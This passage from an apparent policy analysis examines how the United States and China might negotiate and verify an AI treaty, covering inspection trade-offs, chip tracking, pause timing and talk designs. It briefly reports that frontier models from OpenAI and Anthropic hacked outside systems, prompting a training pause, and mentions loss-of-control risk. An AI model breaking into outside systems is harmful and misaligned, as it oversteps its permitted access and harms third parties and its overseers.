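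An AI treaty with two classes of member would be a worse bargain than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology, and countries able to share it promise to help. A country can run nuclear power stations without building a bomb. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in frontier AI, because a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software may also write a company's code. A middle power that promised not to train such a model would give up a commercial industry along with a weapon, and have to rely on American or Chinese suppliers for both.

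In return, it could ask for guaranteed access to the leaders' models and chips, and for limits on the leaders themselves. The nuclear precedent is a reason to put those limits in writing, with deadlines. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had one good chance to use their leverage in 1995, when they had to decide whether to extend the treaty beyond its first 25 years. They extended it indefinitely, and the five nuclear-weapon states still have their weapons. If an AI treaty expired every few years, middle powers could demand something each time in return for renewing it.

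Middle powers also have reason to distrust promises that two great powers make on their behalf. In 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev declared that their countries claimed no "special rights or advantages in world affairs", although the Non-Proliferation Treaty already gave both countries such rights. Wang now wants the United States and China to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", while Guo says the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Middle powers would have more influence at the UN, where they could at least object before the United States and China had settled the terms. Whether recognising only two AI powers would push other countries into rival blocs depends largely on the access those terms allow them.

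## Whether compliance can be checked without exposing secrets

Even governments that accept each other's standing will want proof that the other side is keeping an agreement. More inspection could provide it, but an inspector who can confirm that a data centre obeys the rules may also learn what it can do, whom it serves and how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states have agreed on so few limits on weapons.

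### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, when both would save money by keeping the same balance of power with fewer weapons. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but this doesn't explain why states rarely allow the inspections that could remove that fear.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The argument runs as follows:

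1. Without a deal, the first state arms. The watching state may respond with sanctions, weapons of its own or war, and both bear the cost.
2. A deal saves that cost. The watching state can pass on some of the saving as a reward for not arming, and withdraw it on discovering a violation.
3. The threat works only if the chance of detection is high enough. This minimum is higher when a cheater could arm quickly or gain a lot by doing so.
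4. If spies and satellites detect enough, the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state has to let inspectors in.
5. Inspectors also see things that would help in a war. If they see too much, the watching state does better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal, so there is a maximum safe level of openness.
6. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

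The minimum in step 3 comes from a formula. Leaving out the discount for delay, the watching state can afford a reward large enough to deter cheating if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving from the deal, G is how much better off a successful cheater is than one who gets caught, and k is the cost of trying.

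Suppose, for illustration, that S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.2. The chance of detection in each period then has to be at least 39 percent if λ is 10 percent, and at least 94 percent if λ is 20 percent. If inspections expose too much once they push the chance of detection above 60 percent, a deal is possible when λ is 10 percent but not when it is 20 percent.

In this model, if inspections exposed no other secrets, a deal would be possible no matter how tempting it was to cheat. A state that was sure to catch a violation at once would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. This assumes the state could respond as fast under the deal as without it. A country that has paused its own AI development may need time to restart, so even perfect detection might not be enough for a deal on AI.

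### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded largely to end those programmes. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear for his own safety. Inspectors needed to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites tied to his security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

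American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating, and the same would be true of a Chinese or American refusal to open a data centre. Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is less certain, because Washington wanted to remove Saddam as well as disarm him.

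Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military planes, and conscription let armies expand quickly, so limits on air forces or armies would have required inspectors. The Allies had shown in defeated Germany that such inspections worked. Britain refused to be inspected because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It feared that France would see what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" and stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

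During the Cold War, the superpowers agreed on early limits on missiles in fixed silos, which satellites could count. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was harder because it covered missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the first round of talks (1980 to 1983), Washington proposed inspections at any time and in any place, but its own officials later concluded that they could not accept such inspections at American factories. In the second round (1985 to 1987), the Americans proposed access to a single missile factory. They also devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

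By Coe and Vaynman's figures, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The INF talks are their best evidence, because the same two governments negotiated over the same weapons twice, failing the first time and succeeding the second. But relations between Washington and Moscow also changed between the two rounds, so better inspection methods probably don't explain all of the success.

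### Two properties of the technology

Daley also applies to AI a theory by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe about why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. The theory has two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring, which raises the minimum in Coe and Vaynman's model. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who comes to see one thing will see many others, which lowers the maximum.

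Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed category over time, so the comparison covers 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases: long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites. The technology puts few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. States rely on intelligence or restrict what inspectors can see. |
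| **Hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States need intrusive inspections but can often tolerate them. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970. Almost no agreements. |

The only treaty in the last group, the Biological Weapons Convention, still has no standing verification system. The comparison also suggests a third explanation for the success of SALT I, besides parity and better satellites, which is that American analysts could by then tell Soviet missiles from spacecraft. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union tested missiles and launched spacecraft with the same boosters from the same sites. By 1971 it kept its missiles in silos and launched spacecraft from large, well-known pads.

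AI was not one of the 24 technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe expected it to belong with the worst group. A military AI system may look like a civilian one until someone reads its code, and armies and companies are finding uses for AI in many areas. Vaynman and Volpe suggested restricting what states do with such technologies instead of what they possess, although a government would then discover a violation only after the damage was done.

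They are right about models but too pessimistic about large data centres. Daley places a big training cluster somewhere between a missile silo, which is easy to recognise, and a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An outsider can identify a large cluster from its power supply and cooling equipment, but can't tell what it is computing. Models therefore score low on distinguishability and the biggest data centres somewhat higher, while both score high on integration.

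Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by capping all large training runs, both civilian and military. Inspectors then have to measure a run but not work out its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to make mechanised armies easier to detect. That ban would have ruined the civilian economy, and a low cap on AI training would also give up civilian benefits. A cap also wouldn't address integration, since inspectors would still have to enter buildings that serve banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies.

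### Ways to check an AI agreement

A government would have to check that declared chips are doing only what their owners say and that there are no large collections of undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposes six largely independent methods. The three hardware methods are security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. The table combines these six methods with inspections and chip counts.

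| Method | What it can show | What it may leak | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips each owner has and where they are | The size of a country's computing base and how fast it is growing | Feasible for declared chips; many others have no known owner |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether declared chips are present and connected as declared | Layout, weak points, sensitive customers | Usable now, but slow and labour-intensive |
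| Hardware devices | What kind of work the chips are doing | Code, models or the timing of projects, if the device is insecure | Designs and laboratory tests |
| Training records | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chip time | Training methods and data | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Intelligence | Large hidden sites and unusual purchases | Little that is new about the target, but acting on a finding can expose the source | In use, but weak against small sites |
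| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records and banned research | Secrets unrelated to any violation | Easy to set up; effectiveness uncertain |

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) favours checks on hardware because frontier training needs huge amounts of it and operations on that scale are detectable. Counting works best for new chips, which come from a handful of factories. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

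Satellites can realistically find those chips only at large sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the satellite study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, the software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

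A low compute ceiling is far harder to verify than a high one. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in little more than a day. They would need about three years to reach 10²⁷, the ceiling in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think one would be difficult to conceal. Such a site could reach even the higher ceiling in about four months.

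Inspections are the most familiar way to check compliance. Inspectors can count chips and check cables, but they can't see what a chip is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but cites a judgement that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample chips and continuous monitoring, are not yet feasible.

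Training records are meant to fill that gap. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors test whether the records are honest by rerunning parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. This would require a great deal of trust from Washington and Beijing. The records also have to be nearly complete. If a data centre runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 300,000 chip-days, and inspectors can account for 95 percent of them, 15,000 chip-days remain. At full speed, that is enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than the draft treaty allows. Inspectors would have to account for over 96 percent of chip-days in every data centre each month.

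Hardware devices could make inspection less work and less likely to leak secrets. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every cable that leaves a data centre. Each tap computes a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. An inspector can later pick some of the hashes and have the matching data sent to a secure facility, which checks it for violations. The design does not need a processor that both governments trust. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has yet shown that the design works against a determined state.

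Sensors are at a similarly early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current supplied to a chip matches the work its owner has declared. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200 and include training hidden inside ordinary use. A treaty would need such sensors to work on thousands of chips, even when the owner was trying to fool the sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress.

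A simpler approach would restrict what chips can do instead of monitoring them. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, so the owner would reveal much less.

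Export controls may introduce some hardware checks before any treaty does. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location verification within 180 days as drafted, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also covers checks on who uses a chip and what for. These tools would help Washington watch foreign buyers but give Beijing nothing in return. Chinese officials may be less willing to accept similar devices in a treaty if they come to see these tools as spyware.

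Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch earned $83 million. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project would take a far greater risk, so whistleblowing would probably reveal more about the more open country. Coe and Vaynman found the same imbalance in the Cold War, when Washington pressed for inspections partly because the Soviet Union could already learn so much about the United States.

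A ban on research would depend almost entirely on these methods, because a new algorithm needs no factory and can be written down in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with such a ban. Scher and colleagues also propose that inspectors compare permitted training runs with a list of approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had broken the ban. However, this comparison requires each country to show the other how it trains its models.

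### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) examines how new technology affects the trade-off. Tools that let a government monitor its rival without the rival's permission make agreements easier, because they expose nothing that government couldn't already see. Tools that need permission help only if the owner of a site can be sure what they collect. Tools that make hiding easier hinder agreements, because governments then demand more intrusive inspections.

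AI can help check compliance by searching satellite images for hidden data centres, but it can also expose secrets by drawing conclusions from data that looked harmless when a government agreed to provide it. Daley gives the example of routine compliance reports that reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with data on hiring and power use, they might reveal when its next model is due. A government also has to worry about what better systems will extract from the same records in five years.

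Daley expects fear of spying to create a vicious circle. A government that fears spying provides less data, which makes its rival less sure that it is complying. Domestic critics then call the agreement unverifiable, and negotiators have to ask for still more access. His remedy is "filterability", which means designing each monitoring tool to reveal only whether the inspected country is complying, and letting that country confirm that the tool reveals nothing else. Researchers have reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that such methods would work against a hostile state.

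Another option is a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only violations. Both governments would have to trust it to resist infiltration, and the CIA's use of the Iraq weapons inspections for spying gives them reason to doubt that it could.

### How much time a paused country has

Finding a violation is useful only if there is still time to do something about it. Gan turns this into a condition for a pause in which the leading country stops improving its models and the follower secretly resumes. The leader is still ahead when it restarts if

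min(D + ℓ, R) < T

D is the time it takes to detect the violation, ℓ the time it takes to restart development, R the time left until the pause is due to end, and T the follower's catch-up time. The left side is how long the leader stays exposed. It includes R because the exposure also ends when the pause expires.

Suppose the leader needs three months to detect a violation and two to respond.

| Time left in the pause | Leader's exposure | Follower's catch-up time | Is the leader safe? |
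|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 5 months | 7 months | Yes, with two months to spare |
| 12 months | 5 months | 4 months | No, the follower overtakes a month earlier |
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | Yes, because the pause ends first |

The catch-up time shrinks even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that each keeps adding chips during the pause, so a follower that cheats later has more computing power. In his main example, the catch-up time is 12 months at the start, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. For a three-year pause and a five-month response, his figures imply that the leader is safe until about month 28. It would then be exposed until about month 32, after which the pause is due to end before a cheating follower could catch up.

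Monitoring that is good enough to deter a violation may still leave a country exposed if one happens anyway. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the first 12-month window is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a follower that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A president might reasonably want better odds, which would require much more monitoring.

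As the window shrinks, monitoring must produce findings more often to deter violations, which makes it more expensive. Gan estimates that after 18.9 months the monitoring would cost more than either country gained from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If the two countries also committed to equal amounts of safety research, the agreement would be worth more to both and could last 25.5 months.

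These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the direction of the effect is believable. Gan may even underestimate the effect by counting only the money spent on monitoring, because Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring also exposes secrets. If each year of a pause requires closer inspection, the inspection needed to check compliance could exceed what each side can safely allow before either government runs out of money.

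Gan's condition has two gaps. First, it treats the leader as having lost once the follower passes the leader's frozen models. In his own example, a leader that waited out the whole pause would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, so a brief Chinese lead would matter only if China could do something decisive with it. Second, the condition protects only the leader. China would want to know how soon it could detect and answer American cheating, and Gan assumes a 12-month window for that. Growing computing power closes both windows, so they would close more slowly if the agreement limited new chips as well as new models.

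### Whether verification has to come first

As with START, negotiators worked out how to verify the INF Treaty during the talks rather than before them. But they already had methods for counting missiles, whereas much of the equipment for checking AI training doesn't exist yet. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rules on AI inside weapons would face much greater political resistance.

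Governments could sign an agreement before the verification equipment is ready and rely on people instead. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access, such as stationing inspectors in data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this has a serious drawback, because a person on site sees far more than a well-designed sensor. An agreement would still be possible without the equipment, but it would be more intrusive and therefore easier to reject.

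The engineering should therefore start before the negotiations. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by spending two decades testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley recommends similar testing for AI in much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with separate national or unofficial tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* also calls for verification tools, although Amodo makes measuring equipment for this purpose and would benefit from demand for it.

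Even with better equipment, governments will have to decide how much doubt about compliance is acceptable. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Critics of an AI treaty will be able to argue in the same way about hidden data centres and increasingly efficient algorithms.

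With the methods available in late 2026, the United States and China could each credibly check whether the other had declared its very largest training runs, because those runs need sites that satellites can find. Credibly checking a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations or a ban on research would require more access than either country has ever given the other.

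## What is on the agenda, who attends and who can deliver

Even if two governments knew how to check each other's data centres, they would still have to agree on an agenda. Chinese officials have raised American chip controls whenever AI safety came up, but most American analysts of the talks want to leave chip controls out.

### Chips for safety

Under a proposed "chips for safety" deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips, and China would commit to stronger safety measures in return. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) notes that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and urges it to reject one again.

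China has a reason to link export controls to safety talks. McGuire reports that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on Chinese AI, and Washington wants something from Beijing in the safety talks. If the two countries face a common danger, a Chinese negotiator can also ask why the United States is withholding equipment from China.

Opponents of a trade give different reasons. Sheehan thinks that making AI safe takes a sustained effort by people who want to succeed, so a country that did it as a grudging concession would do it badly. McGuire objects that chips would help China build the capabilities that worry Washington, and points out that the superpowers never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that members of Congress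 who want tougher controls can still support safety talks if the talks leave those controls alone. They want the talks and the controls kept separate in both directions, so Washington should not use the talks to hold back Chinese models either.

Sheehan's argument is convincing for research and testing, where motivation matters, but weaker for promises that inspectors can check. A government can obey a cap on training runs even if it resents it. The timing of the exchange is a bigger problem, because the United States could not easily take back chips it had shipped, while China would have to keep its safety promises year after year. The United States could send the chips in instalments, or rent out computing power that it could cut off, but either would leave China dependent on American goodwill.

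McGuire does not really separate the subjects. He would keep chips off the agenda but tighten the controls until China accepted limits, which to Beijing would look like linking the two without offering anything in return.

On the other side, Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact. Domino Theory, a news site, quotes him calling them "an act of aggression" that failed to stop China from building powerful AI. But if the controls achieve little, lifting them should be worth little to Beijing, and Chinese companies evidently disagree. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, argues more narrowly that harsher controls, and accusations that Chinese progress depends on theft, make technical talks harder. Anthropic, which competes with the companies it wants to restrict, argues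 the reverse in a policy memo. It expects that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would put off safety rules.

The September talks went ahead without any concession on chips, so Mallaby's trade may be a condition for an agreement on limits, but not for talks. Triolo's warning is harder to dismiss, because a dialogue can formally continue after its participants have stopped sharing useful information.

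### Four designs for the talks

In Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel", the purpose of talks is to help each government understand what the other is doing. American officials need not believe a Chinese counterpart who claims to be testing for some danger, but a detailed conversation usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about the problem. This helps them predict what it will do.

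MacCarthy and Schonander borrow this idea and add a permanent forum where specialists from government agencies would meet regularly to compare methods. They suggest starting with three risks: AI that helps hackers, AI that helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that damages critical infrastructure. The specialists would discuss red lines only after repeated contact had restored some trust.

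Even a technical exchange needs rules about what to hold back, because safety technology often has other uses, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns. Singer would have the two sides compare how they organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release. Neither side should reveal specialist biological knowledge or the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data. Access to the models is also contentious. Chinese researchers argue that they can't assess a system they can't use, while many in Washington see this as a request for American technology. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

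The United States set a precedent for sharing safety technology with a rival when it shared permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. RAND attributes this partly to the two countries' earlier dealings, and finds that the lack of such dealings hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason to hold modest talks even if they produce nothing at first.

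Triolo wants to go beyond an exchange of methods and proposes a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, meaning conduct that both governments declare unacceptable. These would cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation by autonomous systems, theft of models, and use by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too ambitious for the next round. A red line on theft alone would be difficult, since the White House accuses Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and the two governments would first have to agree on whether distillation counts as theft.

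The record of earlier US-China mechanisms is discouraging. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a 2015 promise by both governments not to support cyber theft of trade secrets as short-lived and unenforceable. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They would copy the regular meetings of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if the scope stays narrow and both sides find them useful. Officials who already meet several times a year may also be more likely to answer a crisis call.

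The most ambitious of the four designs would put the speed of AI development itself on the agenda. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared ten days before the New York talks and proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a definition of a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing development
- a working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting
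- a joint declaration that both countries should publish their research on aligning and controlling AI
- a statement by the two presidents on the danger of losing control.

The think tank argues that the two governments can negotiate without trusting each other, as long as both understand how bad a loss of control would be. Beijing has its own reason to care, since a runaway model from an American company could cause chaos that threatens the Communist Party's rule. The think tank suggested that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident and then ask directly whether China would consider pacing.

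That is enough for a first conversation. Negotiating limits on pace would again require every condition in the earlier sections, including verification. The September summit produced no agreed threshold for slowing down and no working group on pacing.

| Design | What the governments would do | What they must settle first | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety in parallel (Sheehan) | Improve safety at home and explain their approach | Almost nothing | Neither gains any hold over the other |
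| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Compare tests and safeguards in a permanent forum | A short list of risks, suitable experts, and what to keep secret | Useful methods may also improve a rival's models |
| Crisis mechanism (Triolo) | Warn each other and respect red lines | Definitions, and officials with authority to answer | Nobody picks up, or the lines are too vague to apply |
| Talks on pacing (Center for American Progress) | Discuss when and how to slow development | Willingness to discuss it; for actual limits, a threshold and verification too | Each suspects the other of trying to win time |

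*AI Dialogue with China*, by the free-market think tank R Street, instead advises talking without signing anything. R Street supports crisis channels and voluntary norms but fears that talks will drift into binding limits, and it gives two examples of such limits failing. Japan openly left the naval treaty system after its rivals had spent years building fleets to fit the rules. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 but secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that limits on AI would be more prone to both kinds of failure, because AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage and a forbidden research programme looks just like a permitted one.

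The second example is better, but the convention had no inspections, so it is an argument against unverified bans, not against all agreements. R Street also picks a weak measure when it points out that a model's parameter count reveals little about its capability. Negotiators could count chips or training operations instead, although these also measure capability only indirectly. The three summits of 2026 showed no sign of drift.

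### Expertise and authority

At Geneva in 2024, American technical experts met Chinese diplomats, and the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a deeper problem, the "expertise-authority gap". In both capitals, the people who know how to test frontier models have little power. A team of experts can therefore explain a risk but can't promise to do anything about it. Senior politicians can make that promise but, because they can't test the models themselves, may not notice that its terms are meaningless.

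| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); the Energy Department's nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes, with no lead agency |
| Stop a release | No licensing body; the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 | The Cyberspace Administration, which clears AI services before launch |
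| Lead the September 2026 talks | The Treasury Secretary and the Trade Representative | The vice-premier responsible for trade talks |

CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, has more experience testing these models than any other part of the US government, but its tests are voluntary for companies. Its position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes and does not test models itself. The Chinese foreign ministry can speak about AI abroad but has no power over the cyberspace regulator, the economic planners or the armed forces.

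Both New York delegations consisted of senior trade negotiators, so they were well matched in rank. R Street had objected in May that the Treasury should not be setting technical norms for AI, and neither team's leaders had obvious expertise in testing models. The delegations agreed on an incident channel without defining an incident, as one would expect from such a meeting. Earlier in the year there were rumours that China might send Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. Triolo thought that a figure of that rank would help only if both sides also brought experts on AI, cyber operations and intelligence.

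Staff also have to stay in place. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of any institution with both the technical skill and the authority to keep it going. It expects the new process to take at least one to two years, but hopes the talks will push each government to build the missing institutions. A capable counterpart is therefore another condition that negotiators can meet during the talks.

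### Whether governments can bind their companies

Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reports that in late August 2026 the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian set terms for the coming talks. Washington had to prove that its own companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussion. Officials met three weeks later without such proof, so it was not a precondition for talks, but it was fair to ask whether US companies faced the same rules.

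In June 2026, an executive order asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, for classified tests of the models' cyber capabilities. Ten days later, an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos. Washington later lifted the restrictions on Fable but limited Mythos, the stronger model, to approved American users. The government also got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a "secret, de facto licensing system" and considers the Chinese condition mostly met. That second judgement is too generous, because Beijing can hardly verify rules that Washington has not published. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers, but only from January 2028.

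These measures show that an American president can delay a release within days, but not that a president can stop a company from training a model, which an agreement on limits would require. Lasting limits on training would probably take an act of Congress. The companies might help, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed their employees' appeal for pacing and briefly paused training in July after their models hacked outside systems. But they largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards, and neither has adopted a formal pause.

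China has more formal power over its AI companies. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments and registration from companies that build large language models. But officials designed this system mainly to control information, and it applies to services offered to the public, so it may not cover a dangerous model that stays in the laboratory. Companies also do not always comply. Some reportedly resisted when China's National Data Administration tried to list the data they held. The greater worry for a foreign government is whether Beijing would use its power against a Chinese company that was winning.

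Open-weight models limit what either government can promise. When Washington objected to Fable in June, Anthropic could withdraw it because users reached the model through the company's computers. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Neither Moonshot nor Beijing could recall the copies people had downloaded, and users can modify a model to remove its safeguards. A government can therefore credibly promise only what happens before such a model is released. Testers would have to examine what the model could do with its safeguards removed. After release, a government could use an incident channel to warn the other side about a dangerous model, but not to withdraw it.

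China is unlikely to stop releasing open models, since almost all Chinese models are open and it relies on them to win users abroad. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May against using "AI security" as a reason to treat open-source models as a threat, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Washington is poorly placed to object, because its own policy encourages open models. It also exempted Chinese open models from the June testing framework, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than leading American models do. Some compromise may be possible. Xi called in July for AI to be "secure and controllable", and some experts thought he was preparing to restrict open models if they proved dangerous. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest that the two countries work together to make open models safer, which would not require China to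 stop releasing them.

### Whether political upheaval helps

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that political upheaval makes arms control more likely. The opposite would be expected if agreements depend on officials who stay in their jobs and governments that keep their word. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, using a broad definition that includes demilitarised zones, peace terms and measures against accidental war.

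The book grew out of a dissertation with the same title, in which Vaynman (2014) assembled data on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She compared pairs of states and found that, after allowing for other influences, they were more likely to sign an agreement when one of them was going through a change of leadership or public unrest.

Her explanation is that upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival would cheat won't sign anything. One that is 90 percent sure its rival would behave may not need a written agreement. A new leader or a wave of protests pushes either belief towards 50 percent, which opens two routes:

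- **Hedging.** Governments that had relied on informal restraint write it down and add light monitoring, such as reports on their own activities.
- **Risking.** Governments that had expected to be cheated try an agreement, but only with intensive monitoring.

Suppose a government that agrees to mutual restraint gains 10 if its rival complies and loses 20 if the rival cheats. Intensive monitoring costs 2 and cuts the loss from cheating to 4.

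| Chance that the rival cheats | Value of restraint without monitoring | Value of a monitored agreement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 6.6 | Informal restraint |
| 50% | −5 | 1 | Monitored agreement |
| 90% | −17 | −4.6 | No agreement |

With these numbers, a monitored agreement becomes worthwhile once the chance of cheating falls below about 57 percent, so the government doesn't have to start trusting its rival.

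Vaynman's main case is the INF Treaty of 1987. American officials could not tell whether Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers noted Ronald Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 midterm elections. Neither side knew what these changes meant, and they signed a treaty with intrusive inspections. Her other cases are the peace between Egypt and Israel in 1979, the Lahore Declaration by India and Pakistan in 1999, and the Iran nuclear deal of 2015.

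The United States and China expect the worst of each other, so they would have to take the risking route. The theory predicts that they are most likely to agree on limits when one of them is changing politically. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026, as Reagan's had lost the Senate forty years earlier, and a new president will take office in January 2029. In China, the equivalent would be a successor to Xi, or perhaps a large enough shake-up below him.

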